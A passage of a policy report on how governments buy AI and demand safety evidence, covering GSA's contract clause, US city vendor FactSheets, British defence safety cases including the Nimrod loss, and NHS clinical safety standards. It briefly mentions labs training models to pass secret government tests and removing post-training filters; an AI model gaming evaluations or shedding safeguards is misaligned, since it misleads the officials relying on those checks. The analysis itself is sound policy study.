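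Limiting contract duties to companies that handle government data makes good sense for protecting that data, because a developer that never sees an agency's files can't lose them. It makes much less sense for safety evidence. If an integrator downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never touches government data. The agency's contract then probably creates no duty for the developer, even though it knows the most about the model. The developer has the training records and the red-team results, and the integrator may not have seen either.

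Even where duties do flow down to subcontractors, the evidence of compliance can be weak. The law firm Wiley Rein says in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that a contractor can demonstrate compliance through flow-down terms, records of its own due diligence and attestations from subcontractors, which don't contain evidence that an agency can check. Legal 500 adds that contractors can use existing FedRAMP, audit or certification materials to show that they vetted a subcontractor, and an audit might contain such evidence.

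The narrower scope also leaves gaps. The clause is automatically deleted from a contract if the LLM is incidental to the product, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It might well not cover the building-maintenance software to which a vendor added a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. But GSA made clear that the clause covers document and productivity tools with a built-in LLM, which could help agencies that receive AI as an upgrade to their office software.

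#### Tests, penalties and refusals

Both the March draft and the final clause reserve the government's right to run automated assessments of the model, including assessments of its safety. An agency can therefore produce its own evidence instead of relying on the vendor's. The March draft treated the government's test questions as government data and didn't require agencies to show them to the vendor. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a lab to train a model to pass them, but it also makes it hard for the lab to fix the underlying problem unless the agency shares what it found.

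The final clause also requires one change to the product itself. A system that reasons in steps, searches for documents or acts as an agent must make available to the government a summary of the steps it records, including through an audit trail. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes that this doesn't require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. A lab without such a log would have to build one, and other customers would probably want it too, so this is one of the more plausible ways the clause could change a commercial product.

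GSA's penalties mostly enforce neutrality. Under the March draft, a vendor owed the cost of shutting a system down only if the agency ended the contract because the vendor broke the unbiased AI terms. A vendor that withheld a safety document risked suspension or termination, but didn't owe that cost. The final terms cap the cost at $500,000 on a $2 million order, and at 25 cents on an order at the 2025 price of $1 per agency. For a large lab, losing the contract is the more serious threat.

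The June draft replaced the March draft's "commercial efforts" with a stricter duty to ensure truthfulness and neutrality. The final clause keeps most of the wording on truthfulness but drops the explicit demand for political neutrality. OMB's memorandum still requires agencies to put both principles into their contracts, so an agency that orders through GSA may have to add its own neutrality term.

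One part of the March draft could have made models less safe. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy, and barred the AI from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. Vendors would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could have stayed. But labs could have faced pressure to remove filters and instructions added after training, which are also safeguards. The same draft called for vendors to report any weakening of guardrails that affected lawful use.

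### Who changed whose terms

The drafts show vendors' influence on the government's demands more clearly than they show any change in what vendors do. Industry strongly resisted the March draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions in the June version. GSA added the exception for trade secrets and the cap on shutdown costs. It also agreed to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

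The trade-secrets exception matters most for safety evidence. Labs have good reasons to keep some of what they know about their models secret, and a published list of successful attacks would help attackers. But a vendor that decides what is secret can also withhold an embarrassing result. To prevent this, an agency could read the material under a confidentiality agreement, which the March draft already allowed.

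*GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported in July that contractors wanted more changes after June. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The table below compares the main requests with the final text.

| What vendors objected to or asked for | What GSA did |
|---|---|
| A scope that reached incidental uses of an LLM | Limited the clause to purchases of AI and excluded contractors' internal tools |
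| Flow-down to model developers whatever their role | Tied flow-down to the handling of government data |
| The "unbiased AI principles" | Replaced most of the wording with a duty to make reasonable efforts |
| Possible exclusion of open-source AI | Relaxed the flow-down of foreign-control terms for fully open models, but not for models that publish only their weights |
| More protection for existing intellectual property | Confirmed that vendors keep products and materials they already own |
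| A clause that overrides vendors' commercial terms | Kept the override |

The objections came from large companies as well as trade groups. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics of the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, challenged the clause's scope in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. It also asked for a phased start and warned that the costs could fall disproportionately on some companies.

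Industry objections probably account for much of the result. The changes came after the objections and closely match them. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that the final language included changes some industry groups had requested. GSA might have made a few of the changes anyway, since the first draft was very broad and some of its terms were hard to apply. GSA said it didn't expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, which makes its reasons harder to determine.

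People outside industry had some influence too. At GSA's July listening session, Tillipman, who had criticized the March draft, proposed a test for when records of how an agency uses AI reveal something about its private work. The final clause contains a similar definition, which protects the government's information but gives agencies no new evidence about the model.

GSA kept the right to test, made its power to suspend a model unconditional, and still put its clause above any conflicting commercial terms. Vendors won concessions mainly on who has to comply, what they have to disclose and how much they might owe. Those terms determine how much safety evidence a lab has to produce, so a buyer who wants such evidence should probably expect the hardest bargaining over them.

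### A clause without a formal rule

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, an instruction to contracting staff to use text that differs from the published regulation. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that a deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or adds it to the regulation through formal rulemaking, which includes a public comment period.

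GSA (2026) described the June draft as a way to gather feedback before a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking", although some law firms called it a proposed rule. The summer comments were therefore not necessarily the start of the formal process. According to MeriTalk, GSA still described the rulemaking as a future step when the clause took effect on October 19. No date for the rulemaking was available at the start of October.

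GSA can adopt a deviation quickly and withdraw it without the long process needed to repeal a regulation, so a lab has less reason to redesign its testing around the clause. A formal rule would be a stronger signal, but it would give vendors another chance to ask for changes.

The clause applies to new solicitations, and contracting officers can choose whether to add it to older contracts. GSA planned to add it to its schedules in a November 6 update. OpenAI's 27-month agreement was due to start on October 1, 18 days before the clause became mandatory, so the agreement may be covered only if GSA included the clause early or added it later.

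### California, Congress and the European Union

California's Executive Order N-5-26, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026, tells state departments to recommend certifications in which AI vendors attest to and explain their safeguards against harms such as illegal content, bias and civil rights violations. These certifications would cover a wider range of harms than GSA's clause. The explanations would give the state something to question, but without a demand for test results, it would still be relying mainly on the vendor's word.

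Congress has focused on protecting AI systems from attackers. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law on defence policy, directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering, theft and poisoned training data, and to build it into its purchasing rules. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. Evidence of security would make up only part of a safety case, but an important part, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards. A statute is also harder to undo than a memorandum or a deviation, so labs have more reason to plan for it.

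The European Union's model clauses come closest to requiring a safety case. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The full version requires the supplier to identify foreseeable risks, take measures against them, test the system, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and provide technical documentation. A supplier could do all this without writing the single connected argument that makes up a safety case, but it would have most of the material for one.

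The model clauses are voluntary, so they show what a buyer could ask for but not how many buyers do. They also follow the EU's AI Act closely, so if a supplier produced the documents, it would be hard to tell whether the contract or the law was the reason.

### Whether agencies collect what they can request

There is very little evidence that agencies collect these documents. OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, which must include a way for staff to report output that breaks the unbiased AI principles. But M-26-04 doesn't require agencies to publish what vendors send them or to tell OMB how often they use the enhanced list. An agency could comply by changing its template, even if it never read the system cards it received.

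Compliance plans are similarly limited as evidence. They can show that an agency has assigned responsibility and adopted a procedure, but not whether a vendor refused a request or a contracting officer rejected a poor answer.

GAO's interviews give a better picture of practice, although they largely concern purchases made before the new rules took hold. If agencies still lack technical experts, being allowed to request more will change little. GSA's clause could help agencies that buy through existing contracts, because if the contract contains the clause, they get the right to test without negotiating for it.

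Checking a sample of contract files would settle much of this. An auditor could sample 50 LLM purchases made after March 2026 and count how many files contain a system card, how many of those cards describe the version the agency bought, and how many times the agency asked a follow-up question about the card. If most files contained a card but almost none recorded a question, agencies would be obeying the memorandum without putting any pressure on the labs.

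## What vendors disclose when governments ask

The best evidence on what AI vendors tell government buyers comes from US cities and counties, which have used a form called the AI FactSheet, from the GovAI Coalition, for about two years. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the form. Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write or read them. They found that vendors usually explain what their products are for but give little evidence of how well they work.

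### What vendors wrote on the form

Vendors had submitted the 39 forms by October 2025, and some of the forms aren't public. Two of the researchers, both with expertise in AI governance and evaluation, scored each form independently and then discussed any differences. They used a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, on which 1 means little or no relevant information, 2 means some, and 3 means specific and substantial information. City staff may lack the background to judge a technical claim, so the researchers read the forms as experts would. A low score therefore means that even a specialist could learn little from the answer.

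Vendors did best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 forms scored 3. Twenty-two forms scored 1 on governance, which covers how the company manages the risks of its AI. Some vendors left the space blank, gave a broken link or wrote that their process was still "in progress". On training data, 22 forms scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3.

Evaluation was the weakest topic, and no form scored 3 on it. Kuehnert and colleagues report in one passage that 22 forms got the lowest score and in another that 21 did, a difference too small to affect the finding. According to the second passage, these 21 forms contained no performance results, although the form asks for them directly. Eighteen of the 21 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the vendors that did report results used a public dataset, so a buyer could not rerun the test or compare two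 products on it.

The table gives examples from the study, with the information a buyer would still need to check each answer.

| What the vendor disclosed | Score | What a buyer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| An office chatbot has "high accuracy", according to internal tests and customer feedback | 1 | Any figure at all |
| An office chatbot has a precision of 79.5%, against a target of 90% | 2 | The questions, how many there were, and who judged the answers |
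| The vendor gathered images for an object detector "with proprietary methods" | 1 | What the images show and where they come from |
| A chatbot for residents learned from web pages that government customers had published | 2 | Which governments, and how old the pages were |
| A writing tool learned from a random sample of anonymized text from free accounts | 3 | How the vendor removed personal details |

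The figure of 79.5% is among the more useful answers, but it leaves open how many questions were asked and how hard they were. A chatbot could score 79.5% by getting 35 of 44 questions right, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, or by getting 1,590 of 2,000 right, with a margin of less than two points. A city would learn little from either result if the vendor had picked easy questions.

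A blank answer also doesn't show whether the vendor never tested the product or tested it and kept the results private. If the vendor never tested it, the city's request could lead to a new test; otherwise, the city only needs to persuade the vendor to share the results it already has.

### Why the answers are vague

One reason is that vendors also use the form to advertise. The GovAI Coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, where a city may come across a product for the first time. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that the aim was to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Another wrote on its form that its system could "revolutionize government operations". In response to a question about performance, one vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A buyer would want to know that, but the figure doesn't show how many mistakes the reports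 contain.

Some officials want this kind of answer too. A finance specialist in a small city said she wanted to know how a product would solve the city's problem, and didn't care about the programming.

Vendors have good reason not to admit faults in a public advertisement. The vendor that reported 79.5% disclosed that its chatbot fell well short of its own target. A hurried reader would probably rate it below the competitor that claimed "high accuracy" and gave no number. Unless buyers mark down vague answers, vendors benefit from putting them on the form.

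Vendors also fear public-records laws, which let anyone, including a competitor, request documents that a government holds. "Everything's FOIAed", said one vendor, referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. This vendor, who runs a one-person company, had also found that sharing more with state and local governments led to better opportunities. Another interviewee didn't want to describe the company's methods on the form because "that's our edge". These worries were greatest at small firms, which often have no legal staff to tell them what they can safely disclose.

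Fear of competitors explains some gaps better than others. A competitor could copy a vendor's instructions to the model or its method of further training. An error rate on 500 test questions might help a competitor's sales team, but it wouldn't help its engineers copy the product. Marketing or a lack of testing therefore probably explains the shortage of test results better than trade secrets do.

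### What model developers keep from integrators

Many vendors are integrators, and they often can't say what data the developer used to train the model or how the developer licensed it. Some interviewees suggested adding standard answers for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". This would save a lot of repeated work if the developers supplied the answers.

Federal contractors have the same problem. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association with no connection to the GovAI Coalition, told GSA in August 2026 comments that integrators have no access to a model's architecture, the origins of its training data or the developer's internal testing methods. Major developers sell on standard terms that they won't negotiate, and they don't sign attestations for individual contracts. The association added that contractors often won't know a model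 has changed unless the developer publishes release notes.

The association had an interest in making this gap look wide, because it was asking GSA to excuse contractors who break the AI clause when a developer's refusal to cooperate is the cause. The smaller vendors in the FactSheet study also had a reason to blame their suppliers. But the two groups sell to different levels of government and describe much the same obstacle, which makes the account more believable. Neither source includes the developers' side. Frontier labs publish system cards, which an integrator can pass on to the buyer.

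The gap between what a contractor knows and what the model's developer knows explains missing information about training much better than it explains missing test results. According to the trade association, a contractor can document its own settings, its checks on how the product retrieves documents, and samples of the output. For example, a company selling a chatbot that answers questions about building permits can ask it 500 such questions and count the wrong answers without knowing how the developer trained the model.

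For the most serious risks, though, an integrator depends heavily on the developer. It could test whether its chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but few small software companies employ people who can write realistic requests for help with a biological weapon and judge the replies. If the developer won't share its own test results with the integrator, the city can't get them by adding a question to the integrator's form.

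The association proposed that GSA negotiate terms with the leading developers and publish a list of those it accepts. GSA would then make its demands of the companies that have the evidence, with far more bargaining power than one contractor. The association also asked that contractors be able to rely on existing security certifications, FedRAMP documents and published terms of service. These are easy to obtain, but they mostly cover data security and contract rights, and reveal little about what the model will say. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often use security certifications as a rough sign that a company is well run, because completed FactSheets give them too little information. No comparable certificates exist for bias or the model's behaviour, so agencies still depend there on what vendors choose to disclose.

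### Whether officials can judge the answers

Officials may not be able to use better answers even if they get them. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Three of the researchers later worked on the FactSheet study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

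One official, who manages a privacy programme, said her department asks vendors for an R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, but doesn't know what to do with the number: "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" That depends on the task. An R-squared of 0.5 could be excellent for predicting human behaviour but useless for reading a water meter. Published guides to buying AI mostly leave each city to set its own threshold. Vendors also tend to test on their own private data, so a city can't easily compare them.

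Other officials didn't know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without talking to the vendor about the risk that it would make things up. Johnson and colleagues heard several accounts of vendors that did not report basic information until someone asked for it. This suggests that a standard list of questions is worth having, even if the first answers are poor.

When cities did ask, vendors often refused and cited intellectual property. They declined to complete FactSheets, to break down accuracy by demographic group, or to say whether they would train models on the city's data. What happened next depended largely on whether the city's AI reviewers could block a purchase. In one city, reviewers had to approve every AI purchase, and the city's official policy was not to accept "proprietary" as an answer to basic questions about performance. When a vendor gave that answer anyway, the official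 in charge refused to buy the product. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

The refused purchase is the clearest example in either study of a vendor losing business because it withheld evidence. But losing one sale may not make a vendor answer the next city's questions, especially if that city's reviewers can't block the purchase.

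Some vendors did cooperate. One openly described the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its rules so that staff wouldn't use them where they were less accurate. The disclosure made the city's use of the drones safer without changing the product.

### AI that cities get without a formal purchase

Questions in a solicitation have no effect when a city acquires AI without issuing a solicitation. Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities most often acquire AI this way, though "most often" is a judgement based on interviews, not a count of purchases. Staff can put a cheap subscription on a government purchasing card, use a free tool, accept a donation, or buy under a contract another government has negotiated. One city ran a generative AI trial that cost $5.

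Vendors also add AI to software that cities already use. One city disliked Zoom's AI notetaker enough to stop paying for the service. Others struggled to turn off AI features in office software they needed.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which can cover free and cheap tools as well as large contracts. In one of them, the review was part of a central purchasing system, and an official there was fairly confident it would catch any AI staff tried to buy. Elsewhere, departments could make small purchases that the technology staff learned about only later, if at all.

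These gaps weaken the case that city purchasing can influence frontier labs in particular. Johnson and colleagues found that city staff could get some tools, including ChatGPT, without a formal purchase. A company selling building-permit software is more likely to face a solicitation with a FactSheet attached. The form may therefore put more pressure on companies that build products on a lab's model than on the lab itself.

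### A form that starts a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues think cities should keep using the FactSheet, as the start of a relationship in which vendors can make better disclosures later. For example, one vendor wrote that it handled bias through "a mandatory human review process". That proves very little, but a city could then ask who the reviewers are, how much of the output they see and how often they overrule it.

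Several interviewees described the form this way. One official recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew the city wasn't trying to catch it out. In TechBetter's *New research*, co-author Ravit Dotan advises agencies to judge a form by whether it gives them enough to start a conversation, and vendors to use it to show that they will provide more substance as the relationship develops.

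Following up on a weak document is sensible, and it is kinder to small companies than rejecting them over one bad answer. However, the evidence for this approach comes from people's accounts of their experiences. Kuehnert and colleagues did not track purchases to see how often officials asked a second question or whether they got a better reply. The refusals that Johnson and colleagues recorded show that following up can also fail.

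Fear of public records requests is also a problem for this approach. A vendor that writes a vague form because competitors might read it has the same reason to write a vague follow-up email, which could also be requested. A meeting or live demonstration is less risky for the vendor but may leave no record for an outsider to check. The relationship could then give one official good reasons to trust the vendor without producing audit-ready evidence.

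A city has the most leverage before it signs a contract, but the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. Once problems appeared, several officials regretted the terms they had agreed to. A city that wants more time to question a vendor could start with a short trial, or write its unanswered questions into the contract with deadlines for the vendor to answer them.

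### How much the forms reveal about frontier labs

Of the nine vendor representatives interviewed for the FactSheet study, eight worked at firms with 50 people or fewer, the ninth worked at a firm with at most 200, and none worked for a frontier lab. A large lab has lawyers, dedicated safety staff and direct access to its own models, so it lacks several of the excuses these companies gave. It also has more to lose from an embarrassing result. The low scores are therefore a poor guide to what a lab would tell a large federal buyer.

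Readers can also learn little from the scores about the most dangerous kinds of misuse. The researchers scored intended use, governance, training data and evaluation, but did not score red-teaming separately. A company could get a 3 on evaluation for carefully studying its chatbot's accuracy, even if it never tested whether the chatbot would help someone plan an attack.

Disclosure was largely voluntary and often public. Both conditions probably made the answers worse, although the form had become mandatory for vendors that wanted to join the coalition or sell to its member agencies. But the companies in the study had chosen to take part in a project about responsible AI, so vendors that stayed away might have disclosed even less.

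Nobody measured what vendors did before the form existed, which is the most important limit on judging the effect of government demand. A vendor with a good answer may have copied it from an existing sales document, or may have run its first proper test because a city asked for one. The completed forms don't show which happened, so they provide no direct evidence that the request changed how anyone built or tested a product.

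The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes that states make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. This would give vendors a reason to fill in every box, but they could still give vague answers such as "high accuracy based on internal tests". A mandatory form would get more information from vendors if it replaced some of its open questions with narrow ones, such as how many questions the test had, when it was run, which model version was tested and what share of answers were wrong. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying New York City's law on AI in hiring because it specifies how companies must measure bias.

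Answers to narrow questions would also be easier for a procurement officer to check. An officer who can't interpret an R-squared value can still see that a vendor tested a different version of the model from the one it is selling.

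## Buyers that require a safety case: British defence and the National Health Service

Two British public bodies ask for a safety case, which is much more than a questionnaire. The Ministry of Defence can require one in its contracts. The National Health Service (NHS) in England expects one from companies that make clinical software and another from the organisations that use it. If government demand for safety evidence makes products safer anywhere, the effect should be easiest to find in these two markets.

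### What a defence contractor must produce

The Ministry of Defence's main safety standard for suppliers is Defence Standard 00-056, first issued in interim form in April 1991 and revised many times since. The third issue, in January 2005, replaced prescribed processes with goals, as Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. Contractors can now choose their own methods but have to justify them. The eighth issue, the ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity, presumably because a contractor could treat a recommendation as optional.

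The standard binds a company only if the ministry puts it in the contract, and it covers only products, services and systems that pose a risk to life. It would cover a self-driving military vehicle but probably not an office chatbot. Bidders must submit a draft safety plan and a table showing, clause by clause, which requirements they will meet and why they won't meet the others. The ministry has to agree the plan before any safety work starts.

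The contractor then keeps an "information set" of design and analysis records, which must be complete enough for someone else to review and repeat the work. The safety case draws on these records and must use several kinds of evidence, so that one mistaken test doesn't undermine the whole argument. The contractor must also use methods that could find evidence against its own claims, and report any it finds. Neither the AI FactSheet nor GSA's clause requires as much.

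The standard is also meant to affect what the contractor builds. Safety analysis must start before the design is mature, because a serious flaw can force a redesign. When the contractor finds a hazard, it must consider remedies in a set order, starting with removing the hazard and ending with monitoring. For a language model, this order would favour removing dangerous material from the training text over watching users' accounts for suspicious requests.

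The same requirements apply to off-the-shelf products, and the main contractor must make sure that its suppliers meet the relevant ones. GSA's clause covers only subcontractors that handle government data, whereas the British standard covers suppliers of parts that affect safety. A supplier that doesn't know how the military will use its component gives the integrator a summary of the ways the component can fail, the assumptions behind its tests and the limits on safe use. A frontier lab could plausibly write something similar about a model without knowing every product built on it, and integrators that can't see the lab's tests would find it very useful.

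However, the Ministry of Defence's requirements leave large gaps. The ministry may never receive the safety case itself, because the contractor normally delivers a report that summarizes it. If the ministry wants the full safety case, perhaps to give maintenance work to another company, it has to say so in the contract. The standard gives an independent auditor access to the records, but only if the ministry appoints one. The ministry also acknowledges that it can't enforce a good safety culture through a contract.

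The ministry encourages contractors to use civilian standards where they can, such as those for aircraft software and car electronics, and to fill any gaps. This makes the evidence cheaper to produce, but it means the government is often adopting what commercial customers already require, so the defence standard is not a clear case of government demand shaping the wider market.

### The Nimrod safety case

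On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during in-flight refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Haddon-Cave believed a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

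The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed all three organisations involved.

| Organisation | Its job | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the contractor | Identify and assess the hazards | It left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer |
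| The ministry's Nimrod team | Manage the work and deal with the remaining hazards | It put a relatively junior person in charge, didn't read the reports carefully and approved them anyway |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Give independent advice | It approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

BAE had listed the fire hazard from the duct as number H73 but left it open and unclassified. The ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". So the people who wrote the safety case had found the right hazard but failed to examine it properly. A careful reader of the reports would have had a good chance of noticing that at least 40% of the hazards were unresolved.

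Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights his description of the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, in which staff dug up old design documents instead of doing new analysis. A government that asks for a safety case for an AI model already on sale runs a similar risk. The lab may look for documents that support a decision it has already made, and after millions of uneventful conversations, everyone may come to see the work as a formality.

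The ministry had its own reasons not to examine the safety evidence closely. It was trying to cut the costs of the organisation that supported its equipment by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had displaced safety as a priority. A contractor risks little by submitting poor evidence to a customer that is short of time and money and expects good news.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. He wanted the ministry to bring safety cases in-house, make them more focused and proportionate, and rename them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles for writing safety cases, which include keeping them short and easy to understand. In response to the review, the ministry set up a safety regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in April 2010. The government accepted 80 of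 the recommendations, 18 of them only in principle (Military Aviation Authority, 2014), but rejected the new name.

The advice to bring the work in-house is a problem for anyone who wants AI vendors to write safety cases. Haddon-Cave thought that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking", and more documents from the vendor would not have fixed that. Haddon-Cave (2017) later told the nuclear industry that the old system's faults included "routine outsourcing", obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. An agency that buys a chatbot can't write the whole safety case, because it didn't take part in training the model. But it could write the part about its own staff and users, and would probably learn more from doing so than from reading somebody else's version.

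### What the ministry asks of AI suppliers

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets rules for every British defence project that includes AI. It addresses the ministry's own staff, who must pass many of its requirements on to suppliers. The document requires an analysis of the risks that AI adds to a system, and these risks must be included in the system's wider safety case. Where appropriate, suppliers must also show that they comply with Defence Standard 00-056.

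The testing rules require developers to keep separate data for training the model, for testing it during development and for a final check by a different team. Developers must also show how the system behaves at the edges of the conditions it was designed for, and that it stays safe outside them. After an update, they must test the old behaviour as well as the new, because training a model on new data can make it worse at things it used to do well.

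These rules fit a system that a contractor builds for the military, such as one that recognizes vehicles in drone footage, much better than they fit a frontier lab's general-purpose model. JSP 936 requires a record of where all the data used to train and test the AI came from, including data from third parties. An integrator can't produce that record for a large language model unless the lab tells it where the training text came from. JSP 936 also requires the official responsible for the risk to have adequate information about any existing model, including its known errors and weaknesses, before it is reused.

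If ministry staff enforced these two rules strictly, a lab that wanted its model in safety-related military systems would have to disclose more. But JSP 936 offers other ways to proceed. A supplier that uses third-party software must make a "compelling" argument that this hasn't undermined confidence in the result, but the lab need not contribute to that argument. If evidence is missing, ministry teams may have to do extra checks themselves.

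Engineers can also design the rest of the system to contain the model's mistakes. The Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI may create risks hard to quantify in a safety case, and says it can't yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation". For example, a model might suggest a route for a drone, and ordinary software might reject any route that enters closed airspace. The safety case would then rest mainly on the ordinary software. This is sensible engineering, but it greatly reduces the pressure on the lab, because the ministry can accept the system without understanding the model.

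In some applications, the difficulty of checking AI will present too much risk, and the ministry's JSP 936 forbids its use in those cases. If officials are willing to enforce this ban, suppliers have a commercial reason to produce better evidence. In other cases, officials may accept some wrong outputs as long as the overall result is safe, or they may accept an argument that the AI is no riskier than the human or machine it replaces.

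It is less clear how much of this happens in practice. The ministry's cover note describes JSP 936 as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. The UK Defence Journal reported that by 2025 each major defence organisation had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow later reviewed the directive's requirements and found eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence and arguments are adequate, according to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary of their report. Without an agreed way to judge this, the senior officers can't do much with a safety case.

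Suppliers appear to respond to the directive, at least on paper. NOVA (2026), the maker of an AI product, publishes compliance documents for ministry buyers and large defence contractors. It names a responsible person, rates its own overall risk as "moderate" and limits the product to the lowest of the government's security classifications. The documents' layout follows JSP 936, so the directive very likely prompted them. They are the vendor's own account, though, and a company can write them without changing its product.

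### Clinical software in the NHS

In the NHS, the manufacturer of a health IT system writes a safety case for the product under a standard called DCB0129. Under a companion standard, DCB0160, the hospital or surgery writes another for the way it will use the product. The second safety case covers matters the manufacturer can't control, such as how busy the staff are and which other systems the product connects to.

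Each party keeps a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt a patient, what reduces the risk and how much risk remains. Each also writes a clinical safety case report, arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable and citing the evidence. The Health Foundation, a British charity, says a safety case typically also has to show that someone will keep monitoring whether the risk controls work.

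The manufacturer and the hospital each have a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with training in risk management, to approve the documents. The manufacturer's officer may be careful and honest but works for the company that wants to sell the product, so the hospital's officer is often the first outsider to read the argument. If that officer is overworked or simply trusts the manufacturer, the second signature adds little protection. QinetiQ signed off the safety case for the Nimrod, but this did not prevent the crash that killed the crew.

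AI note-taking tools show how this works for a product that may run on a frontier lab's model. They listen to a consultation and draft the medical record or a letter to the patient. The table gives an invented hazard log entry for one such tool.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The note leaves out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned |
| Possible causes | Background noise, or a model that drops details when it summarizes |
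| Possible harm | Another doctor prescribes the drug |
| Manufacturer's controls | Tests on recorded consultations, and a separate box in which the doctor confirms allergies |
| Hospital's controls | Doctors read each note before saving it, and a colleague checks a sample |
| Remaining risk | A hurried doctor approves the note without reading it |

Writing this entry could easily change the product, because a company might add the confirmation box only after someone had to write down how an allergy could go missing. The hospital also learns from the entry that its main protection is a tired person reading carefully.

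The manufacturer's tests still need critical review. Suppose the manufacturer plays the tool 300 consultations in which the patient mentions an allergy, and the tool records the allergy correctly every time. The true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a hospital with 50,000 such consultations a year would have about 500 notes with a missing allergy before any doctor checked them.

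In guidance issued in 2025, NHS England, which oversees the service, told organisations to apply both standards to these tools. Later that year it warned that non-compliant products were in use. The requirement had not kept them out, even though it had existed for years and explicitly included a safety case. The likely explanation is that staff can start using a cheap or free tool without a formal purchase, as they could in American cities. A doctor who signs up for a note-taking app may never deal with the person responsible for requesting its safety case.

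The NHS is also an imperfect test of purchasing power, because the two standards have a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. Some note-taking tools may also count as medical devices, which are subject to separate rules. A company that writes its first hazard log before selling to a hospital may therefore be responding to the law as much as to the customer.

#### Whether the demand reaches the lab

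The company that sells a clinical product counts as its manufacturer and must write the safety case. If the company builds the product on a general-purpose model, the lab that made the model doesn't have to write a safety case for the product. The company can test the product without the lab's help, so the hospital can get good evidence without the lab doing anything new.

The lab is most likely to feel some pressure when it updates the model. The company's 300 test consultations provide little evidence about a version it hasn't tested, so the company will want advance notice and the option to stay on the old version for a while. Many of the lab's other business customers want the same things for reasons unrelated to patients, so if the lab provides them, it will be hard to attribute this to the NHS.

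A demand about training would be different. If the tool kept inventing symptoms and the company could not stop it with instructions or filters, the company could ask the lab to fix the model, switch to a competitor's model or stop selling the tool. A large clinical software company might be a big enough customer for the lab to consider a fix, but a small one would probably have to switch. The NHS's demand would then change which model the company used, but not necessarily how any lab trained its models.

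### Do required safety cases prevent harm?

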